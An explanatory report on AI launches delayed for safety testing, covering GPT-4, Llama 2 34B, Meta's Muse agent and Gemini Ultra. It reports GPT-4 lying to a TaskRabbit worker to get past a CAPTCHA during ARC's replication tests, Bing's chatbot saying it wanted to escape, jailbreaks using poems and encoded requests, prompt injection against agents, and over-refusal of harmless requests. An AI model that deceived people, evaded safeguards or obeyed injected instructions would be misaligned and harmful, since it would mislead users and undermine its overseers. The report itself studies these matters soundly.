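# AI model launches postponed for safety testing

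## What counts as a launch delayed for safety testing

AI developers sometimes delay a model they have finished or announced, saying they need time for safety testing. OpenAI has given this reason for several products, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the GPT-6 Astra models of 2026. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have given similar reasons for postponing products. Some delays lasted weeks and others most of a year, and at least one model, a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2, was never released.

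Outsiders often struggle to tell how much of the wait before a launch went into safety, because developers test a model while still building it, rarely publish their internal schedules, and may use the same months to cut costs or find enough servers. Judging a case therefore takes some knowledge of what happens between the end of training and the public launch.

### From a training run to a product

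*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release. Pretraining uses the most computing power. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and can continue a text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

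Post-training turns this raw model into a usable assistant and includes training it to refuse harmful requests. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers people prefer and penalises it for answers they dislike. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. A company that says a model has "finished training" may therefore mean either pretraining or post-training, which can end months apart.

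Capability tests measure what a model can do, including tasks that could be dangerous if misused, such as writing attack software. Some can start early, on the base model, before post-training. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, which suggests that GPT-4 gained most of its knowledge in pretraining. Tests on newer base models can miss more, because a growing share of capability gains now comes from post-training. More testing time does not guarantee a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

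Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Unlike capability tests, which mostly produce scores, red teaming produces a list of failures to fix.

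Many of the fixes are safeguards, measures that limit harmful use of a released model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists several layers for GPT-6 Astra, including trained refusals, automatic classifiers that detect abuse, and later detection of abuse that got past both. Engineers have to build each layer before anyone can test it, so a company may spend most of a "safety testing" delay building safeguards. OpenAI's account of the Astra delay mentions both strengthening the protections and testing them.

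Outsiders learn most of this from the system card, the developer's own report on how it tested a model and what it found, which is published at or near launch. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI said it would publish the details of its safety tests in a system card at launch. During a delay, the public therefore usually has little more than the company's announcement to rely on.

The last step may be a staged rollout, in which the developer releases the model to a small group first and to wider groups later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms, and estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staging works only while the developer controls access. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service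 before releasing the model itself, and the trained parameters leaked after 12 days. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, so any testing meant to affect the release has to come before it. Staged rollouts also make launch dates ambiguous. A few dozen testers may get a model months before everyone else, and the length of a delay depends on which release counts as the launch.

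Several of these steps happen at the same time. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), red teamers tested successive snapshots of GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, from early March to late June 2024. In one phase, 30 of them tested a version with early safeguards, and in the next, 65 tested versions with improved ones. OpenAI turned some of their findings into new automatic tests and in some cases used them to generate more training data. Other steps must happen in order. Post-training needs a base model, and a final check is worth little unless it covers the version that ships, so it has to come after the last change. A delay that only safety testing can explain is most likely to occur between that change and the launch.

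The final period before launch is hard to define for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, and that tests before deployment are not enough to predict how agents will behave in use. If so, some of the testing will take place after launch, however long the developer waits.

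### Three things that go by the name of delay

In this report, a launch counts as delayed for safety testing if it comes later than an announced date, or later than the model was ready, and safety work is given as a reason. Three different situations fit this definition or come close.

The clearest case is a product that arrives later than the company publicly said it would. OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT, is an example. Anyone can count the days of delay, but the announced date may have been more a hope than a plan, or as vague as "the coming weeks".

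Other launches had no scheduled date. The company finished training a model or showed a preview, then launched it much later. Examples include GPT-4, which launched months after it was trained, and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Whether such a gap was a delay depends on how long the remaining work would have taken anyway, which usually only the company can determine from its own records.

Some delays never end in a release. Meta said in 2023 that it was delaying the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and it never released it. GPT-6.1 Astra may be another example. OpenAI halted its rollout on September 28, 2026, over safety concerns that its researchers had raised, as the television station KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Without a launch, the length of the delay can't be measured. The developer also may not publish a system card,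 in which case outsiders never learn what the tests found.

A postponed launch can look like a cancelled one for months, as happened with GPT-2, the precedent for all these cases. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version of this text generator because it feared misuse. In May it changed its stance to a "staged release", as MIT Technology Review reported, and it released the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, called this a "delay of nine months" that left time to analyse risks between releases. At the end of the delay, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the caution had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

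### Delayed launches and delayed training runs

A postponed launch is different from a postponed training run, though headlines often use the same words for both. When a company postpones a launch, the model already exists, so staff can use it, outside evaluators (such as the research group METR or the UK AI Security Institute) can test it, and the company can draw on it to build the next one. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer holding periods before release as slowing AI development, because capabilities keep growing at the same pace. Nobody can test a model whose training run has been postponed, since it does not exist yet, and the company spends the time on other work, such as security against theft or better training data. Anthropic postponed a training run when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November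 2026 to January, though a reader could easily take the headline of Mathur's report, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, to mean a launch.

Some safety delays affect both a model's development and its release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development as well as its release, including a two-week pause in certain training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI may not deploy a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the safeguards must also be adequate during development, whether or not the company plans a launch. Reaching Critical can therefore delay training and release at the same time, and the two delays need to be counted separately.

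### The problem of the counterfactual

Safety testing delayed a launch if the model would have launched sooner without the testing. Because that earlier launch never happened, someone has to estimate its date.

A hypothetical model finishes pretraining on January 1 and needs five months of post-training before anyone would want to use it. Red teamers test successive snapshots from March to May, and the company launches the model on June 1. The company can truthfully say that it launched five months after pretraining and spent three of those months on red teaming. But the model would have launched on June 1 even without red teaming, so the testing did not delay it.

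Suppose a test in the last days of May finds a serious flaw, and fixing it and testing again takes three weeks. The launch moves from June 1 to June 22, so safety work has delayed it by 21 days. If the servers would not have been ready until June 15 anyway, safety work has delayed it by only 7 days. In general, let *S* be the day the safety work ends and *R* the day everything else is ready. The product launches on the later of the two days, and the delay caused by safety work is *S* − *R*, or zero if *R* is later. Companies sometimes disclose *S* but hardly ever disclose *R*.

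This way of counting can be unfair to developers in two ways. First, post-training includes safety training, so a developer with no interest in safety might have finished it before June 1, which would make the true delay more than zero. Second, a company that schedules two months of red teaming from the outset and launches on the announced day is counted as having no delay. The length of a delay is at best a rough measure of how much time safety work took, and a poor measure of its quality.

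Outsiders can usually count the extra time, meaning the days from the date first planned to the actual launch, or from the end of training if the developer gave no date. Extra time measured from the end of pretraining is an upper limit on how long safety work delayed the launch. Extra time measured from a promised date is not an upper limit, because that date may already have included time for testing. The starting date may also rest on the company's word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's training delay, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so Anthropic's own documents were the only source for both the plan and the change of plan. The same objection applies to most delays where the company had not publicly promised a date.

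### Questions for each case

Given these difficulties, the total number of days says little until one has asked the following:

- What date did the company promise, and to whom? A public date gives outsiders a starting point that the company cannot quietly revise.
- What reasons did it give? Announcements often mention safety along with reliability or computing capacity, and the order and wording can change from one statement to the next.
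- What else was unfinished? This is the question about *R*, and evidence for it tends to come from later interviews, leaks or the product itself.
- Who tested what, and for how long? Staff, hired red teamers and outside evaluators have different freedom to publish bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing theirs if they share unflattering results.
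- What changed in the product? A new filter, a withdrawn feature or a higher refusal rate is better evidence of useful work than a number of weeks. If nothing visible changed, the tests may have found nothing, or the company may have been waiting for something else.
- What failed after launch? A failure of a kind that the developer had tested for counts against the testing. One that nobody had thought to test for is weaker evidence, since a longer wait might not have caught it.

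## GPT-4: seven months between training and launch

OpenAI had not promised a release date for GPT-4, so the delay has to be counted from the end of training, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates to August 2022. The company launched the model on March 14, 2023, for paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers. The wait was roughly seven months, or between 195 and 225 days depending on which day in August training ended.

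OpenAI reports spending six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment. In the launch post, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company described this as "iteratively aligning" the model, using lessons from adversarial testing and ChatGPT. On its product page, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it had spent the six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", and in the system card it described them as a period of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The eight-month figure that also circulates comes from an earlier version of the system card. The current version has "six" and a footnote adding that some safety work, such as tests of earlier snapshots of the model, began sooner. OpenAI evidently kept editing the card long after the launch, since it now mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released later in 2023.

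The figures are compatible, though none of them is the length of a delay. OpenAI began preparing the launch in early August and had worked on it for a little over seven months by mid-March, a period that touches eight calendar months. Six months of alignment work would have begun in mid-September, although OpenAI has not given a starting date.

### What the red team did

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education, healthcare and AI alignment. They tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards, then later versions with some of the safeguards in place. OpenAI worked in rounds, guessing which areas were riskiest, having the experts test them, adding safeguards and testing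 again.

In the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) reported that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most about one full-time employee's year, and cost perhaps $50,000 to $200,000. OpenAI's own staff surely worked far longer, but the company did not disclose their hours. Seven months is therefore a poor measure of how much outside testing GPT-4 received.

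The testers still found serious problems. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could be used as a chemical weapon. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found somewhere to make it. Other testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, but its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short code samples but was poor at exploiting them.

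Many of the testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studied how the model might help in a cyberattack on military systems, was surprised at first by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer during the testing period. Their testimony is some of the best outside evidence that GPT-4 changed during those months, because they compared successive versions of it.

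Other testers were less satisfied. Roya Pakzad, who tested the model in English and Farsi, found open stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions. She also found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, also complained of prejudiced answers. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had built and tested its safeguards mainly in English.

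Some testers doubted that any amount of red teaming before launch could be enough. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told Murgia that systems behave differently once people use them in a real environment. Aviv Ovadya, then at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. He proposed "violet teaming", in which a company works out how its model could harm an institution or a public good, then supports work on defences that use the same model. These defences would take additional time and depend on people outside the company.

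### What changed in the model

OpenAI used the testers' findings to train GPT-4. After the chemistry tests, for example, it collected more data to teach the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous substances. It also had a copy of GPT-4 grade the answers of the model in training. The grader used a written rubric to classify each answer, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, harmful content or an acceptable reply. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It had its models rewrite forbidden requests into almost identical permitted ones, and used the grader to check that GPT-4 did not refuse those. The company also trained new classifiers, separate from GPT-4, to monitor for abuse.

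OpenAI published pairs of answers from the early version and the launch version. When a user asked how to kill as many people as possible for one dollar, the early version listed ideas and the launch version refused. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early version refused and lectured the user about smoking, while the launch version suggested local shops and duty-free stores. So the extra training added some refusals and removed others. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the system card, so they can't show how often the model behaved either way.

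The headline numbers come from OpenAI's own tests, most of them on prompts that outsiders cannot see:

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 at launch | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to requests for disallowed content | 82% fewer | GPT-3.5 |
| Factual answers | 40% more likely | GPT-3.5 |
| Sensitive requests handled according to OpenAI's policy | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a public set of prompts | 0.73% of the time | GPT-3.5, 6.48% |
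| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions | about 60% | an earlier version, about 30% |

The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have complied with about 7. Besides the figure for factual answers, OpenAI reported a gain of 19 percentage points on its internal factuality tests. If both figures describe the same tests, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so GPT-4 still got about a third of those deliberately difficult questions wrong.

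Judging the effect of the extra months would require comparing GPT-4 before and after the safety work. Comparing it with GPT-3.5, the older and less capable model behind the original ChatGPT, mixes the effect of that work with the effect of a better base model. The closest result OpenAI published is for TruthfulQA, a test on which the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and most of the improvement came with post-training. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data included questions from the test.

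Post-training improved the model's behavior but made its confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the average difference was 7.4 points.

In the system card, OpenAI called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases", and printed examples of users getting around them. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted another example from the card, in which the launch version agreed to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. After the launch, the software engineer Shane Jones found that GPT-4 would sometimes pass on encoded requests for images that it refused in plain English. OpenAI had tested for these kinds of failures and knew about several of them on launch day. More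 time might have reduced them, but OpenAI had decided to handle the remaining problems through monitoring and later updates.

### The test of autonomous replication

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and earn the money to keep running there, without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that ran the code it wrote and let it delegate work to copies of itself. The model was then given tasks it might need to do this, including setting up another language model on a server, hiding traces of its activity and carrying out a phishing attack, which tricks someone into giving up a password.

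In the best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

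In ARC's tests, a person acted as GPT-4's browser and carried out its commands because the model had no good way to use the internet. Barnes, the head of ARC's evaluation team, explained this in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. She did not think this help affected the conclusions much, because she expected working browser tools to arrive soon. By the time of the interview, OpenAI had already released plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to outside services.

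Even with this help, GPT-4 failed. It managed some of the parts but could not reliably combine them. In the phishing task, for example, it identified the necessary steps but took them in the wrong order, preparing to send an email linking to a website it had not yet built. Because people had assisted the model and corrected some of its mistakes, its failure left some margin for safety.

However, the margin applied only to the versions that ARC had tested. OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in question, which can bring out abilities that prompting alone misses. ARC also never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had held back the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the system card that no one could reliably judge these risks until ARC had tested the final model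 and done its own fine-tuning, but it launched GPT-4 before that happened.

METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) came out three days after the launch. Barnes called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", though she did not believe models of the time could pose very large risks. ARC had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had made no formal commitment to let the results influence the launch. The exercise was useful, but more as practice for an audit than as an audit, and it is weak evidence that outside testing determined when GPT-4 came out.

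### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also feared that a striking new model would set off a race in which companies lowered their safety standards and developed AI faster. It called this "acceleration risk" and cited it as one reason for the six months of safety work.

To estimate the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months, to September 2023, would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

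OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March. In the system card, it said it had doubts about a quiet launch because recent releases had shown the limits of this strategy for products with new and easily accessible abilities. It gave no reason in the card for rejecting the longer delay. The company may have thought that another six months would add little to the first six, or that competitors would use the time to catch up.

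OpenAI described the forecasting method as experimental, and the published summary does not give the size of the predicted effect. A small reduction in acceleration might not have justified delaying the model by half a year. Still, the forecasters had offered a reason to wait even if GPT-4 passed every test, since launching it could increase the pressure on others to hurry.

### Bing chat and the reported test in India

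Some members of the public used GPT-4 before its March 14 launch without knowing it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had opened a preview of a new chatbot in its Bing search engine in February. The day after the launch, as Fortune (2023) reported, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose during the preview, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and told him it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft could have introduced this simple safeguard before the preview opened.

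Microsoft had received warnings. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before Roose did, and Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* dates similar complaints from a public test in India to November 2022. Semafor also reported that early testers had noticed problems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it. Both accounts can be true, since a company can assess a product thoroughly and still release it with faults its testers have reported.

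For years it was unclear which model was used in the Indian test. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that it was GPT-4. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had gone ahead against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a safety board the two companies had set up to review models before release. OpenAI's directors had not approved the test either. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

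Microsoft at first denied to the New York Times that the Indian test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. In Madhyamam's account, Microsoft did not also confirm that the test lacked clearance; that claim rests on the New Yorker's interviews and documents. Microsoft has said elsewhere that the joint board, whose procedures date from 2021, reviewed GPT-4. This is consistent with the report, because the board could have reviewed the model after the test in India had begun.

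If the report is right, users in India were trying GPT-4 while experts hired by OpenAI were still testing it for dangers. Barnes warned in 2023 that giving a model to early customers could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's months of testing protected the public only from the versions OpenAI controlled.

### Delay or ordinary development

GPT-4 was almost certainly not ready in August 2022, though OpenAI's account is easy to read as saying that it was and that the company then held it back for safety. "Finished training" very probably refers to pretraining. Part of the later training used answers that ChatGPT's users had reported as false, and ChatGPT did not open to the public until the end of November, so OpenAI cannot have completed that part before December.

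Much of the safety work was also needed to make GPT-4 a usable product. OpenAI found that its expert testers struggled to get useful results from the base model. The post-training that taught GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests also taught it to follow instructions and make things up less often. By launch, human judges preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on about 70% of the prompts tested.

However, a version that followed instructions existed well before March. Microsoft thought one version was good enough for a public test in November and another was good enough for the Bing preview in February. OpenAI could presumably have launched something similar around then, and its use of forecasters suggests that it saw the launch date as partly a choice.

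It is plausible that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for several weeks, but not for seven months. Bing's earlier use of the model allows a rough estimate of the delay. If the version in the February preview was ready, OpenAI launched about five weeks later than it could have. If the version in the Indian test was ready, the gap is about four months. Both estimates are probably too high, since the behaviour of Bing's chatbot was a good reason to think that neither version was ready. They also assume that only safety work held up the launch.

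The record of tests on the finished model is much shorter. The only dated safety test of the launch version is OpenAI's internal adversarial testing, which the system card dates to March 10, 2023, four days before the launch. OpenAI had tested several similar versions before then, and it has not said when it made the last change to the model.

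## Meta's Llama 2 34B and its Muse delay of 2026

In July 2023, Meta launched Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models. It had trained models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and released all but the 34-billion-parameter model (34B). Each size came as a base model and as a chat model with post-training for conversation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave the reason for holding back the 34B in a footnote to *Llama 2*: "a lack of time to sufficiently red team".

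"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" calls this a delay in a footnote, but its main text says only that Meta was not releasing the model. The paper gives no new date, and Meta has never released either version of the 34B. Pretraining the 34B took nearly a third of the computing time used for the whole family. Outsiders know more about it than about most withheld models because the paper includes its test results alongside those of the other Llama 2 models.

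### The red teaming Meta did

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including Meta employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors. Some specialized in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They tried to get harmful answers on topics from human trafficking to medical advice, using tricks such as hypothetical questions, misspellings and very long conversations. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called the findings "marginal" and wrote that Meta had dealt with them, but gave no details. All the testing focused on answers in English.

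The testers found that early versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it. Asking for a song or a poem also reliably got around refusals. Meta used the testers' conversations to train the next version, which the testers then attacked. Meta repeated this cycle several times over several months.

Meta tracked progress by measuring how often testers got the model to give a forbidden answer. For the 7B model, the average fell from 1.8 successful prompts per tester per hour to 0.45. Meta also retried the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds, and each new version resisted about 90% of them on average.

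Judging by these numbers, a few more rounds could have improved the 34B considerably. But Touvron and colleagues gave the hourly figure only for the 7B. They did not report how many hours of red teaming each size received or how much Meta would have considered enough, so it is impossible to tell how far short the 34B fell.

### The 34B model's safety results

Meta also tested the chat models' safety with a fixed set of 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. An answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it one of the two lowest ratings, which meant a mild to severe breach of Meta's safety guidelines.

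Touvron and colleagues published the overall violation rates only as a chart. They noted that the 34B's rate looked similar to that of Falcon, another developer's open model of similar size, but Falcon's average rating was much lower, at 3.88 out of 5 against 4.45 for the 34B. Falcon's answers were usually only a sentence or two long, which made them less likely to be unsafe but also less helpful.

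The more useful comparison is with the other Llama 2 models. When the paper came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, wondered why its chart showed "worse safety" for the 34B. In his article *Llama 2*, he took this to be the reason for the delay and noted that the problem was most visible in conversations with several turns. The result is odd, because Meta had trained all the smaller chat models partly on answers selected from the 70B. On a test of this size, though, chance alone could move a violation rate of, say, 5% by about one percentage point in either direction.

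The automatic tests did not single out the 34B as unsafe:

| Size | Released | Toxic text from the base model | Toxic text from the chat model | Truthful and informative answers from the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Yes | 21.25% | 0.00% | 57.04% |
| 13B | Yes | 26.10% | 0.00% | 62.18% |
| 34B | No | 21.19% | 0.02% | 67.20% |
| 70B | Yes | 24.60% | 0.01% | 64.14% |

The toxicity figures come from ToxiGen, a public set of prompts about different social groups, and the last column comes from TruthfulQA. The 34B chat model had the best TruthfulQA score in the family, and its toxicity was almost zero. But neither test involves a determined attacker, so a model could do well on both and still produce unsafe responses during red teaming.

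The figures therefore give the stated reason some support. Meta had clearly tested the 34B to some extent, and the chat model seems to have done worse than the other Llama 2 chat models on the test closest to red teaming. "Lack of time" may have meant that Meta had found a problem and could not fix it before the launch, rather than that it had not looked for one. The results do not show that the 34B was unusually dangerous, since its violation rate was close to that of a model already in public use.

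The 34B's test results do not suggest that Meta held it back because something had gone wrong in training. The model beat the much smaller 13B on both mathematics tests, by 42.2 to 28.7 and by 6.24 to 3.9. On most other capability tests it came between the 13B and the 70B, as one would expect from its size. One summary table seems to show the 34B behind the 13B in mathematics, with a score of 24.2 against 28.7, but it gives the average of the two tests for the 34B and only the score on the easier test for the 13B.

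### Withholding one size of a family

Withholding the 34B could prevent harm only where it would have been more useful to a wrongdoer than the models Meta released. The 70B scored higher on almost every capability test, including a broad set of exam questions (68.9% to the 34B's 62.6%), so anyone who wanted help with a crime would normally have preferred it.

The 34B's one advantage would have been needing less hardware than the 70B. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert described a compressed 70B that ran in 36 to 38 gigabytes of graphics memory. The 34B, compressed the same way, would have needed about half as much. More people could have run it, but they could already run the 7B and the 13B.

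The footnote is least convincing as a reason to withhold the base model. Base models have no refusal training, and Meta released three of them, advising developers to do significant safety tuning before using them in a product. The 34B base model produced toxic text slightly less often than any of those three. Red teaming seems unlikely to have found a problem in it that didn't apply at least as much to the 70B base model.

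Anyone who downloads the weights can remove even the chat models' refusals by training them further. Within days of the launch, Lambert asked how people might undo Llama 2's safety restrictions this way. He also passed on a claim from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that its tools could fine-tune the 70B model on a single data-centre processor. OpenAI tested this kind of deliberate misuse before it released its open-weight model in 2025, whereas Meta's red teaming mostly measured how the chat models behaved without further training.

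The chat model's violation rate is still worth measuring, because many developers would have put the 34B into their products unchanged and exposed their customers to its extra violations. Meta also couldn't have assumed that test results for the 7B or the 70B would apply to the 34B, and the violation rates suggest that they did not. A company that can't recall a model after release has good reason to test every version separately, even if this leaves a gap in the range. On this view, delaying the 34B was sensible quality control, though it did little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

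More safety training would also have had a drawback, because Touvron and colleagues found that it led the chat models to refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but more common on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, where Lambert put the highest rate at 27%. In the first week after release, users complained that the models would not explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" a computer process. Meta had known about this failure before the launch but released the three other sizes anyway.

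Meta later published Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter model intended for programming. Users could also train it for conversation, so the delay described in the footnote no longer kept them from using an open model of this size.

### Muse, a delay announced after the launch

Unlike the 34B's delay, which the public learned of on the day Llama 2 launched, Meta's next delay, of Muse, became public only after it was over. On September 15, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that the company had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's Telugu edition (2026) printed the post in full.

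Some reports misidentified the product. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), for example, called Muse an AI model. Meta's main language model is Muse Spark, while Muse is a personal agent that runs on it and can send emails, book travel and buy things for its user. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad"* (2026) understood Zuckerberg to mean the agent, which is almost certainly right. Meta had launched the agent on September 8, only a week before his post, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

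Meta continued to improve and release the Muse Spark model while it held back the product built on it. The company had introduced the model in April and released version 1.3 on September 2, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

Zuckerberg described the length of the delay only as "several months". He did not give the original launch date, so nobody outside Meta can calculate the exact length. If Meta had always planned to run the agent on Muse Spark, the delay is unlikely to have been much longer than the five months between the model's first version and the agent's launch, and it could have been much shorter.

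Zuckerberg did not describe any tests either. ETV Bharat's English report mentions further safety testing and security reviews, but his post mentions only a "focus on safety and security", which could equally mean building safeguards. He added that Meta already used independent evaluators "in several areas", but did not say whether Muse was one of them.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the first version of the model, offers the best clue to what needed work. Meta reported that Muse Spark did well on most safety tests but was vulnerable to prompt injection when it acted as an agent. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A chatbot fooled this way may give a bad answer, but an agent with access to someone's inbox and bank card could send their private messages to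 a stranger or spend their money. Meta might reasonably have decided that the model was safe enough for its chatbot but not yet for Muse.

There is less evidence about the agent itself. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that pre-launch tests had found prompt injection attacks that occasionally got past Muse's safeguards. It did not identify the testers or give a success rate, and Meta has not confirmed the report. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's staff used an outside framework to help test Muse Spark, but those tests were of the model, not the agent.

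Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported on June 25 that Meta was hiring the founders of Virtue AI, which made tools for automated red teaming and for monitoring AI systems in use. An internal memo connected the hires with Meta's work on more capable agents. If the founders worked on Muse at all, they had about ten weeks before the launch.

Muse has safeguards that could plausibly have taken months to build. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, separated from everyone else's. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it asks the user before sending an email or making a purchase.

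These measures limit what an attacker can achieve after fooling Muse, which is a sensible approach if Meta could not make the model resistant. They could still fail if users approve requests without reading them, or if the same attack fools Sentinel, as it might if Sentinel also relies on a language model. In the launch announcement, Meta gave no test results for either problem and did not mention a delay, though it referred readers to two other documents on Muse's safety and design. It also postponed one privacy feature, encryption with a key that only the user holds, until later in the year.

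Zuckerberg brought up the delay a few days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He replied that each company could set its own pace, and cited Muse as proof that Meta had done so without asking its competitors to go first. His account may well be true, since the safeguards are real and a vulnerable agent would have been a serious liability for Meta, but his statement is the only evidence that they delayed the launch for months.

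## Google's Gemini Ultra and Microsoft's Recall

Google announced Gemini Ultra on December 6, 2023, while it was still testing the model, whereas Meta disclosed Muse's delay only after the launch. Ultra was the largest of three models in Google's new Gemini 1.0 family. A smaller model, Pro, went into Google's chatbot, Bard, the same day. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), by Google's chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory, said Ultra would follow "early next year". It said Google was still completing "extensive trust and safety checks", including red teaming by outsiders, and training the model further on human feedback.

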